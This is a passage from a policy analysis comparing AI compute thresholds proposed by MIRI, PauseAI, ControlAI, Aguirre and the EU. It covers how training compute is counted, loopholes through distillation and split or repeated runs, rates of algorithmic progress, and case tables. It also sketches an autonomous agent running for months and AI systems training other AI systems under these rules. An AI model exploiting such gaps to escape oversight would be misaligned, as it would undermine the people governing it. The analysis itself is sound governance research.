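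An operation's weight also depends on how many bits its number format uses. A multiplication in 8-bit format counts as 1 "standard FLOP". The suggested weight is 0.7 for a 4-bit format, 1.2 for 16 bits, 1.3 for 32 bits and 1.33 for 64. These weights reflect the idea that extra bits add little to what a model learns. They are open to negotiation, and the proposal suggests basing them on experiments in which training runs differ only in number format.

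The suggested weights cover only multiplications, while the usual formula for training compute counts both a multiplication and an addition for each connection. A regulator who took the list literally would therefore get half the usual total. The differences between the weights matter less, since the highest is only 1.9 times the lowest.

The safe harbour is the most useful part of the proposal. A developer does not have to account for a run's history if everything in the run started as random numbers or as randomly ordered data that provably existed before September 2021. The date probably marks the time before AI-written text became common. An old web archive would qualify, and an inspector could compare the developer's files with it. This avoids the problem of stray passages from Grok 4, because text that existed in 2021 cannot contain any.

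But a model trained this way would contain no information about the last five years. Almost every commercial developer would want newer text and would then have to account for its full history, the same difficulty that Aguirre's method faces. The safe harbour suits scientific models better, particularly those trained on old measurements.

### MIRI's limit on each run

Scher and colleagues count by training run, which they define as any process that adjusts a model's parameters through learning or search. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and large searches in which a developer trains many versions to find the best settings. A search of 100 trials at 2 × 10^22 FLOP each would total 2 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed the cap, whereas Aguirre would count only the trial that a person chose.

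The draft has no rule for adding runs together. A developer may train a new model with 10^24 FLOP and then post-train it with another 10^23, for a total of 1.1 × 10^24. The post-training limit applies to each run separately, so twelve runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model would each comply but add up to about 1.1 × 10^24, eleven times the limit for a single run. A short clause limiting the cumulative total since the agreement began would close this gap.

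The draft has no rule for distillation either, nor does the earlier treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Generating text with a teacher model is inference because it does not adjust any parameters, and the draft does not restrict inference on old models. Companies could therefore use the largest models of 2025 and 2026 to teach any number of student models.

Inspectors could still stop much of this. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and the developer must submit all its training code and data in advance. The list of approved methods that Scher and colleagues propose would also cover data generation, so the technical body could leave distillation off it. Whether a distillation run could go ahead would then depend on the list and the two inspectors rather than on the FLOP figure.

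For MIRI's purpose, leaving the teacher's training compute out of the student's total does limited harm. A student rarely outperforms its teacher by much, and the teacher is already in use, so distillation alone should not make the strongest AI much more capable. Counting the teacher's compute would also forbid nearly all distillation, because most good teachers took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Leaving it out is more worrying if a developer combines several teachers that are good at different things, then adds reinforcement learning. A small student is also easier to run outside a monitored facility.

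### Modified models in the other rules

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is cumulative and covers compute used in activities intended to improve a model before deployment. The Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among these activities, so *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* concludes that fine-tuning probably counts. The compute a teacher model uses to generate training text should count too, but it is doubtful whether the teacher's own training does, since its developer may have trained it for other reasons. It is also unclear how to count training after release. Companies often keep updating a model while people use it, and the words "prior to deployment" could either exclude that compute or add it to the next version's total.

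Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold instead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have become a new covered model, while one fine-tuned with less would have been a "derivative".

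The European and Californian thresholds are similar for an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, because a third of that is 3.3 × 10^25. For Grok 4, a third is 1.7 × 10^26, so a company could modify it with more than seven times GPT-4's training compute without becoming a provider in Europe. Under the Californian bill, the threshold would still have been 3 × 10^25. A proportional rule works well for deciding who should do the paperwork, but it is a poor basis for a cap because it allows more compute for modifying stronger models.

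For modified models, ControlAI's application licence depends on whether the change significantly increases what the model can do, not on how much compute was used. It could therefore cover effective fine-tuning that uses too little compute to be caught by any FLOP count.

ControlAI's brief sets the training licence threshold at 10^25 FLOP but has no rule for what counts towards it. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but neither company has crossed the threshold. The application licence doesn't cover this case, because the original model has no licence for it to build on.

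Under a strict reading, ControlAI's proposed ban on AI systems that develop other AI systems would outlaw distillation at any scale, because the teacher model generates the student model's training text. ControlAI should say whether it intends the ban to cover distillation.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends a narrower count that leaves out discarded branches, because information from them does not go directly into the final model. It would also leave out recomputation, where a developer throws away intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again when needed. Recomputing all of them once adds about a third to the operations in a run. The Forum's brief allows approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent, and a developer would have to report only the best variant of each model every six months.

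These rules are sensible for reporting, but the 5 percent matters more under a cap. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, it is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's training compute. The brief has no rule for distillation or synthetic data, a serious omission because both are now common practice at the companies that wrote it.

### One distilled model under each rule

The example from the start of the section can now be worked through. The student has 10 billion parameters and its training takes 10^23 FLOP. By the formula used earlier, it reads

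10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.7 trillion tokens.

Suppose that the teacher wrote a tenth of that text, or 170 billion tokens. The teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If it learned from 15 trillion tokens, it uses about 560 billion parameters for each token, and writing a token takes two operations per parameter. The writing therefore takes

2 × 5.6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^11 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP,

twice as much as the student's training. Had the teacher written all of the text, it would have needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice MIRI's cap. The sizes and the one-tenth share are invented, and a reader can replace them.

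| Rule | What counts | Total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, read literally | student's training | 10^23 | below every threshold in current law |
| MIRI | student's training | 10^23 | allowed with approval |
| EU AI Act, on the likely reading | student's training and the teacher's writing | 3 × 10^23 | below the 10^25 threshold |
| Aguirre | student's training, the teacher's writing and the teacher's training | 5 × 10^25 | must register; 5 percent of the cap |
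| 2023 compute-graph proposal | the same, weighted by number format | 5 × 10^25 in 8-bit, 6 × 10^25 in 16-bit | no figure proposed; forbidden if the limit is MAGIC's 10^24 |
| ControlAI | not defined | 10^23 to 5 × 10^25 | training licence needed only on the wider count |

The totals differ 500-fold or more, far more than the difference made by the choice of number format or the error in most estimates. That ratio is half the ratio between MIRI's and Aguirre's caps. Comparing two plans by their headline figures alone could therefore lead someone to misjudge which is stricter for a model of this kind.

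Counting the teacher's compute makes little difference to what Aguirre forbids, because a student of a legal teacher is nearly always legal too. It has more effect on liability. His exemption from strict liability for models trained with little compute has a cutoff of at most 10^26 FLOP, so no student of Grok 4 would qualify, however small. The student's developer could still claim an exemption on other grounds, for example that the model is weak or does only one narrow task.

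One teacher can also serve many students. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* generates each set of answers once and uses it for students of several sizes. Dividing the teacher's share among the students makes sense for an energy bill but not for a cap, because a thousand students of the 5 × 10^25 FLOP teacher would each be assigned only 5 × 10^22 FLOP of its training, though each had learned as much as if it were the only one. Aguirre's definition avoids this by counting the full history of each model separately.

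### Runs split or combined

All of the rules count compute per model or per run, so moving a run between buildings doesn't lower its total. This matters because Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters. An inspector who sees only one site sees only part of the total, so somebody has to add up the records from all the sites and know that they concern the same model. For hardware, Scher and colleagues treat chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are.

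If developers report compute once a year, a single training run could also be split across two reports. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend the longest could last a full year by around 2029. Aguirre's total has no time limit, so splitting a run this way would not affect it.

Splitting a run between companies is harder to deal with. A company that distils a rival's model usually sees only what the model's public interface returns, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. It doesn't know how much compute was used to train the rival's model, and outside estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Under Aguirre's rule, the company would have to report a Training Compute that it cannot calculate. His proposal to attach a certificate of FLOP to every output would solve this for services that companies run themselves, but not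 for models whose weights are public, because whoever runs the model could leave the certificate off.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief adds up the compute of combined models if the developer has trained them together, at least partly. If a company joins three models of 4 × 10^26 FLOP each and trains the result for a further 10^25 FLOP, the total is 1.21 × 10^27 FLOP, which exceeds Aguirre's cap. If the three models take turns working on a problem without any joint training, each counts separately as 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Some developers average the weights of two models without further training, which the brief does not clearly cover.

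Under *Keep the Future Human*, the Output Compute of the three cooperating models is about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, however loosely they cooperate. This figure better describes what produced the answer, but it would have no legal effect because the appendixes cap only Training Compute and inference speed.

MIRI's draft has a similar gap for enlarged models. If a developer adds parameters to a model from 2025 and continues training, the draft's definitions could class this as post-training of an old model, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP, or as training of a new one, with a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

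### An agent that runs for 116 days

The distinction between Training Compute and Output Compute matters most for an AI agent that works on its own for months. Suppose the agent runs at 10^20 FLOP/s, the highest speed Aguirre would allow, and gets no human input. Each step depends on its earlier notes, so every operation since the start belongs to the causal graph of its latest output. That total reaches 10^27 FLOP after 116 days.

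The Training Compute of the agent's model counts towards the agent's total, which shortens the period. An agent based on Grok 4 starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and has 58 days left.

If a regulator follows Aguirre's main chapter, which caps the compute behind any output, the agent must stop on day 58 or day 116. His appendixes cap only training and speed, so under them the agent could go on indefinitely.

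On either reading, the rule limits the agent once it trains something. If it writes the training text for a new model, or adjusts its own parameters using its notes, all the compute used to produce that text or those notes becomes Training Compute. After 116 days the agent could not legally train even a tiny model on what it had written. This is probably the best feature of Aguirre's accounting, because he worries most about AI systems that improve AI systems, and each round of improvement would use up some of a fixed allowance.

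The allowance is very large, however. If each copy of a model like Kimi K2 runs at 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the agent would consist of about 30 million copies working together. A research group of 300,000 copies would run at 10^18 FLOP/s and take 32 years to reach the limit, but it could do a great deal of damage much sooner.

Human input also resets the count. Suppose a manager reads the agent's report every three months and rewrites part of the plan. If that is a significant change, the graph stops there, and the agent's count restarts from its model's Training Compute. Aguirre does not define how much a person must change, or whether changing one paragraph removes the history of the rest. If small changes count, ordinary supervision would keep an agent at this speed below 10^27 FLOP indefinitely, provided its model was fairly small. The cap would then in effect limit how long an AI works without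 human input. That may be worth limiting, but a regulator would do better to set a number of days directly, because days are much easier to count.

The other rules hardly affect such an agent. It doesn't adjust any parameters, so MIRI's draft would treat its work as inference on an old model. MIRI would rely on its research ban and on inspectors at the data centre to stop the agent from developing better AI. The EU Act counts only work done before deployment. ControlAI's ban on AI systems that develop other AI systems would apply from the first day if the agent did that kind of work and the regulator detected it.

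### What an outsider could check

All current laws depend on developers to report their own totals. *FLOP around and find out* argues that a treaty between rival countries can't assume these reports are honest and will need a technical way to estimate a run's FLOP. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* examines the two usual methods, based on hardware and on the model's parameters, and finds difficulties with each, particularly for models with complex designs.

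The hardware method suits a rule that counts whole runs, like MIRI's, because chip records show the most compute a run could have used. MIRI relies on this when it argues that outsiders can verify training FLOP by monitoring chips, though its researchers concede that FLOP counting still has ambiguities to resolve. The estimate is too high if the chips were idle part of the time, but a rule can allow for that. Successive runs on one model are harder to count, because the inspector must know that they belong together. Comparing the models' weights can help, since a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's.

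The Frontier Model Forum's exclusions are harder to verify by inspection. A chip looks equally busy whether it is recalculating an old result or calculating a new one, and a discarded trial looks the same as a successful one until the developer discards it. An inspector would need the developer's code and logs to subtract either. If the rule counted everything, a developer could keep its total down by wasting less computation, and nobody would have to argue about which operations were useful.

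Aguirre's total is the hardest to check, because neither the chips nor the finished weights record where the training text came from. An inspector can read samples of the text, but can't reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote it, or whether a person significantly changed it. The 2023 safe harbour is the only recursive rule that avoids this problem, because an inspector can check files against an archive, but a model trained under it can't learn anything recent.

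ControlAI's test for modified models needs no compute records, because an outsider with access to both versions can give them the same exams and compare the scores. The regulator would have to define a significant increase, and a test could miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. Testing still seems more promising than counting compute for distillation, since a regulator can measure the student's abilities but often can't measure the teacher's compute. Testing can also check PauseAI's limit of 86 percent on MMLU once a model exists. The limit would apply to a distilled student as it would to any other model with the same score, whichever of the totals in the table its developer reported.

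## How long a fixed number holds as methods and hardware improve

A cap of 10^24 FLOP will allow stronger models in 2030 than it does today, however carefully inspectors count. Developers keep finding better network designs, training recipes and training text, so the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls *a*-fold each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* allows what today takes

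C × a^t FLOP.

With *a* = 3 and *t* = 2, this gives the ninefold drift that MIRI's cap could undergo before a treaty starts. To hold ability steady, an authority has to divide its cap by *a* every year, so it needs to know roughly how large *a* is.

### Measured rates

The threefold figure that MIRI and many others use comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a curve for a model's error in predicting text:

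error = A ÷ (N × g^t)^α + B ÷ (D × h^t)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. With each year of progress, one parameter becomes as effective as g parameters were the year before, and one token as effective as h tokens were. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the compute needed for a given error falls by a factor of g × h each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that it halved about every eight months, a 2^(12/8)-fold, or 2.8-fold, drop per year. Their 90 percent interval runs from 2 to 22 months, so the yearly rate could be anything from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

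Epoch AI's later estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b rises as methods improve. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got 0.168. Among the strongest models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or 5.9-fold. The weak point is k, which rests on only twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold rate and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. The full range is from no progress at all to 50-fold.

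Both estimates leave out much of what developers gain when they copy an existing model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher, measures that gain directly. For each of 13 levels on a combined test index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them. In the median case, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. A mean weighted toward the levels with better data was about 60-fold, but it drops to about 25-fold without one level at which compute apparently fell 30,000-fold a year.

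A commenter objected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model had used an unusually large amount of compute for their ability, which makes any developer that caught up with them look efficient. When Scher left both out, the mean fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. The commenter nevertheless forecast a 13-fold fall for the following year. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

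DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher also forecast that by 29 September 2026 somebody would have matched it with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of MIRI's cap. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, moved it to a new version that same month, so current scores are not enough to tell whether he was right.

Other reviews fall between these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay giving its author's own view, has a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, attributes a total gain of less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year, to changes in the core training method since 2018,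 excluding the Transformer.

The table applies the formula to these rates. The time for a tenfold gain is log 10 ÷ log *a*. Matching Grok 4 under PauseAI's cap takes a 50-fold gain over the methods of mid-2025, since Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly rate (*a*) | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^25 | Years until 10^25 FLOP matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core methods only | 1.3 | 8.8 | 15 |
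| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Scher, weighted mean | 60 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

PauseAI's cap would begin to allow models as good as Grok 4 in the second half of 2026 at Scher's rates, or in early 2029 at the threefold rate.

The rates in the bottom rows, though, describe catching up with existing models. This is fast partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, and partly because everyone knows the level is reachable. Neither advantage helps a developer surpass the strongest existing model. If a cap stopped all larger runs, small models would close the gap quickly and then improve more slowly. Scher's 16-fold rate therefore describes how soon a capped developer could equal the best old models, and the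 lower rates are a better guide to progress after that. This matters most to MIRI, which considers the old models safe enough to use and worries about what comes after them.

### Whether progress would continue under a cap

Developers were also using far more compute each year during the period these rates cover, and part of the measured progress may be a by-product of that growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same error. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a loose error target and a twenty-ninth to reach a stricter one.

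Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical for notable models of 2023, gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text multiplies the gain by 3.7, also mainly at large scale. Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted multiplies it by only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,400-fold, and the two gains that depend on scale account for 88 percent of its logarithm.

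A company that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards changed only its budget would seem to make steady algorithmic progress. Under a fixed cap, the part of the measured rate that comes from growing budgets would disappear. Gundlach and colleagues write that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow progress in methods. But their largest experiments used around 10^18 FLOP, so they extrapolate across several powers of ten. They also ran no experiments on better training text or on anything invented after 2023.

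How long a cap holds depends on how fast models of constant size improve, which can be roughly checked in two ways. Andrej Karpathy recently matched OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less than the original's roughly $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tentatively splits this into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using chips better, 5-fold from better methods and 8-fold from better text. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed, by 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take 4.4 years to match what 10^25 achieves now. The second check compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same compute and scores far higher on the MMLU exam. The Epoch essay derives a rate of two- to fivefold a year from GPT models of this kind, though OpenAI may have trained the newer one partly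 on text from larger models.

Together, these suggest that effective compute under a cap with no other restrictions would still grow perhaps two- to fivefold a year for the first few years. Better training text is a large part of the reason. Surge AI, which sells training data, earned more than $1 billion in a year, and developers could keep buying expert-written examples and exercises without training any model above the cap.

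A low cap also leaves plenty of room for experiments. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so developers need to try them at full size. Under MIRI's number, full size is 10^24 FLOP. A company with 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation gets through that in

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds,

or about seven hours, and could run more than 1,200 such trials a year. Under Aguirre's cap, one full-size trial on the same chips takes 289 days. The strictest cap would therefore do the least to stop a rich developer from finding out what works just beneath it.

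Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as compute because better methods reduce the size of cluster that inspectors must watch. If methods become three times as efficient each year, that size shrinks threefold a year, until ordinary computers become dangerous. Starting from their limit of 16 H100s, the threshold would fall to one H100 after 2.5 years and to a single RTX 4090 gaming card after about 3.5. They also worry about sudden advances as large as the Transformer, which would give little warning, and about approaches to AI that need far less compute from the start.

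If Scher and colleagues' whitelist of approved methods worked perfectly, *a* would be close to 1 for runs above 10^22 FLOP. They think the research ban can work because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to contribute to the research, and officials can interview them. But better training text is harder to police than a new network design, because someone who writes good chemistry exercises may be writing them for students. MIRI says only that its agreement would limit improvements in data "to some extent".

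Automation could break the pattern. Finding better methods is ordinary research and engineering, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects AI to take over relatively early. The Epoch essay argues that this probably wouldn't cause an explosion in progress, because a lack of compute for large runs would hold the automated researchers back. It still gives about a 15 percent chance of a roughly 100,000-fold gain in a single year. That gain would let a run of 10^22 FLOP, the largest that MIRI would leave unsupervised, do the work of a 10^27 FLOP run. ControlAI's proposed ban on AI systems that develop other AI systems addresses this case more directly than any compute threshold does.

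### Ability gained after the main training run

The formula covers the main training run, but developers can also improve a model afterwards. According to the estimates surveyed in the Epoch essay, a single technique for doing this typically improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. On science and mathematics exams, reasoning models gained roughly as much as they would have from ten times the compute. A reasoning model trained with 10^24 FLOP can therefore compete on such exams with an older kind of model trained with 10^25. These techniques already exist, and MIRI's whitelist could hardly exclude them all.

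Ho, Denain and colleagues show that such a change can come suddenly. A forecast based on their data up to September 2024 would have been too low a year later, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A regulator who set a cap in summer 2024 based on the trend at the time would have had to revise it within months.

Reinforcement learning after the main training run uses compute, so a rule can count it. Scher believes that for the vast majority of the models he studied, post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as the main run. That may explain why MIRI's limit for post-training is a tenth of its main cap, although MIRI does not say so. The limit would allow a normal amount of post-training for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

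Long reasoning also uses compute each time someone runs the model, and caps on training don't count it. Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s does apply, but it is high enough to allow millions of copies. MIRI's draft doesn't restrict inference on old models. Scher and colleagues accept that this could become a problem and cite reasoning models as an early sign. They expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training, which is one reason they want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model.

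Price won't limit inference much either. Scher cites an experiment in which a language model produced working attacks on software for about $24 each, and research estimating that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. If that continued, a task that takes $10,000 of computing now would cost between $10 and $80 in three years. Better methods account for closer to a threefold fall a year, and cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for the rest.

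### Cheaper chips

Faster hardware lets more developers afford a training run of a given size, but it doesn't change what a training cap allows, because 10^24 operations produce the same model on any chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that operations per dollar grow about 1.3-fold a year, which matches the doubling every two and a half years that Nora Belrose assumed in writing for PauseAI's readers. At that pace, a run that costs $1 million now would cost about $270,000 in five years and $100,000 in just under nine.

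Methods improve threefold a year and hardware provides 1.3 times as much computation per dollar, so the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^25 FLOP and $10 million to train today would cost $10 million ÷ 3.9^3, or about $170,000, in three years. Most of that drop comes from better methods. Through better methods alone, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

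Better methods make a fixed training cap too lenient, because developers can train stronger models under it. As chips get cheaper, a fixed facility threshold such as ControlAI's 10^17 FLOP/s covers more hospitals and small firms each year. Lowering every threshold in the plan to correct the training cap would cover even more of these smaller owners. Regulators need to revise the two thresholds separately, and may have to raise the facility threshold in the same year that they lower the training cap.

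### Compute as a measure of risk

These drifts are the core of the case against compute thresholds. MIRI's note on its own thresholds cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) on the loose link between compute and ability, the unsettled rules for counting compute, and the effects of later training and inference, which researchers understand much less well than those of the main training run. Developers also differ at any one time in how much compute they need to reach similar performance. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and, by the Epoch essay's figures, performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A cap of 2 × 10^26 FLOP that summer would have forbidden Grok 4 but allowed GPT-5.

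An outdated compute threshold does less harm if it serves only as an initial filter for deciding which models to test, as Heim and Koessler recommend, because officials can lower it after a dangerous model falls below it.

MIRI's researchers point out that officials can apply a compute threshold before training. They also argue that compute tracks ability better once research stops, because methods then hardly change. This is a good argument for a cap that comes with a research ban, but anyone who wants MIRI's number without the ban needs another justification for it.

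The other plans rely less on a fixed compute number. ControlAI's list of forbidden capabilities and PauseAI's exam limit do not weaken as methods improve, and Aguirre relies mainly on liability and his risk tiers below his cap. For a developer who expects to stay under 10^27 FLOP for years, how fast the cap loosens hardly matters.

### Who may change the numbers

Every plan that depends on a compute figure has to revise it regularly. To keep a cap from loosening by more than a factor of two at the rates above, an authority has to halve it every 7.6 months if progress is threefold a year, every three months if it is 16-fold and every two months if it is 60-fold.

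MIRI's draft, with its thirty-day emergency changes, comes closest to that speed. MIRI describes the thresholds as open to change "as needed", so they can rise or fall. But a lasting change needs a unanimous Executive Council, so the United States or China could block a reduction, and the old number would stay in force while restricting less each month. Requiring unanimity makes sense for raising a cap, but for lowering one it favours whichever country gains more from the delay.

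Aguirre's international agency could also raise or lower his cap, though each cut would need the consent of the affected companies' host governments. ControlAI leaves its thresholds to a national regulator's board, which could decide faster than any treaty body. But boards in different countries could choose different thresholds, and a developer could train where the threshold was highest. PauseAI's limit on exam scores needs no reduction as methods improve, although officials would have to replace the exam if developers learned to make their models score low on purpose.

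A scheduled reduction would solve part of this. The treaty could divide the cap by three every year unless the council voted to keep it unchanged, so a veto would let the cut go ahead. Officials could correct the schedule by testing the strongest models trained just under the cap. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, however, the cap would fall after 4.2 years to 10^22, the level MIRI chose so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

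ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Threefold annual progress over that period would compound to 3^20, or 3.5 billion-fold. To keep pace, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 performs in a third of a second. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but their data contain no directly observed gain near that size, and they found no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones. Progress at a fixed size would probably slow long before 20 years were up. Even at the 1.7-fold annual rate from the GPT-2 comparison, the cap would have to fall about 40,000-fold, to a run that one H100 finishes in seven hours.

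## The same cases tested under every plan

MIRI has the lowest training cap of the four groups, but its plan isn't the strictest in every case. PauseAI's approval rule covers smaller models, and a 1,000-chip data centre needs a licence under ControlAI's plan but not under PauseAI's. The table lists every figure, with a dash where a plan names no number. The Aguirre column contains one author's proposals because the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter gave no figure.

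| | PauseAI | ControlAI | Aguirre | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification threshold | – | – | 10^25 FLOP in training, or 10^18 FLOP/s | – (developers report when they apply for approval) |
| Licence threshold for training | 1 billion parameters (example) | 10^25 FLOP | – (depends on the risk tier) | 10^22 FLOP |
| Cap on training | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or 86% on MMLU, unless safety is guaranteed | – | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
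| Cap on post-training | – | – | – (counts towards the 10^27) | 10^23 FLOP |
| Rate cap on a running system | – | – | 10^20 FLOP/s | – |
| Registration or licence for hardware | – | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s in a fast-connected cluster (1,000 H100s) | more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Compute limit for keeping ordinary liability | – | – | at most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s | – |

A plan may still restrict a case marked with a dash. PauseAI asks governments to track GPUs and inspect data centres but does not say from what size. Scher and colleagues would let MIRI's technical body limit how fast chips run and read memory, and which number formats they use, but they also give no figure. ControlAI forbids certain capabilities in models of any size.

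### Nine cases

The verdicts below use five words. "Free" means that no rule in the plan applies, "reported" that somebody must declare the run or the hardware, and "licensed" that somebody needs approval first. The other two are "forbidden" and "unclear". Some cases need assumptions, which a reader can change:

- The hobbyist fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters for a week on one RTX 4090. At 40 percent utilisation this takes 3.3 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 604,800, or about 8 × 10^19 FLOP.
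- The university trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 560 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 5.6 × 10^11, or 10^22 FLOP.
- The driving model has 2 billion parameters and takes 10^23 FLOP.
- The service runs Kimi K2 for a million people at once. At the earlier figure of 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s of hardware per conversation, it needs 32,000 H100s.

| Case | PauseAI | ControlAI | Aguirre | MIRI |
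|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, one card | licensed, read literally | free | free | free |
| University run, 10^22 FLOP | licensed | free | free | free, but licensed if any larger |
| 16 H100s | free | free | free | free, by a tenth of a percent |
| 1,000 H100s | free | licensed | unclear | reported and monitored |
| Run the size of DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10^24 FLOP | forbidden by its exam score | free | reported, or licensed if it can work alone | forbidden |
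| Run the size of GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | forbidden | licensed | reported, or licensed if it can work alone | forbidden |
| Run the size of Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | forbidden | licensed | reported, or licensed if it can work alone | forbidden |
| Driving model, 10^23 FLOP | unclear | free | free to train | licensed, perhaps with approval presumed |
| Large service on an existing model | licensed | licensed | free or licensed, depending on the wiring | reported and monitored |

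PauseAI's rule covers "new training runs of AI models above a certain size", and its example threshold, one billion parameters, is an eighth the size of the hobbyist's model. The page does not say whether fine-tuning counts as a new run. If it does, the hobbyist needs an international agency's permission to train on a gaming card for a week. The other three plans require nothing of the hobbyist, except that Aguirre counts the compute used to train the original model, so fine-tuning a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP would mean registering a run of that size.

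Whether the university needs approval under PauseAI's plan depends on how it divides the compute between parameters and training tokens. If the researchers choose 900 million parameters and 1.85 trillion tokens, the run still takes 10^22 FLOP but needs no approval. Under MIRI's draft, only total compute matters, so a run just above 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $10,000, needs approval from the American and Chinese inspectors. Most universities would presumably stop at 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP to avoid this.

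The draft's wording is unclear about clusters of exactly 16 chips, but 16 H100s fall just under MIRI's limit of 15,840 TFLOP/s. At 989 TFLOP/s each, they reach 15,824. Scher and colleagues also give three servers of eight H100s in one building as an example of a covered cluster, which suggests that two such servers would not be covered.

Aguirre's threshold has the same problem at 1,000 chips. The cluster reaches 0.99 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits, just under the threshold, and about twice the threshold at 8 bits. Aguirre counts in 16-bit operations but doesn't specify how to convert from other precisions, so the owner cannot tell whether the cluster needs a remote governor's permission to keep running.

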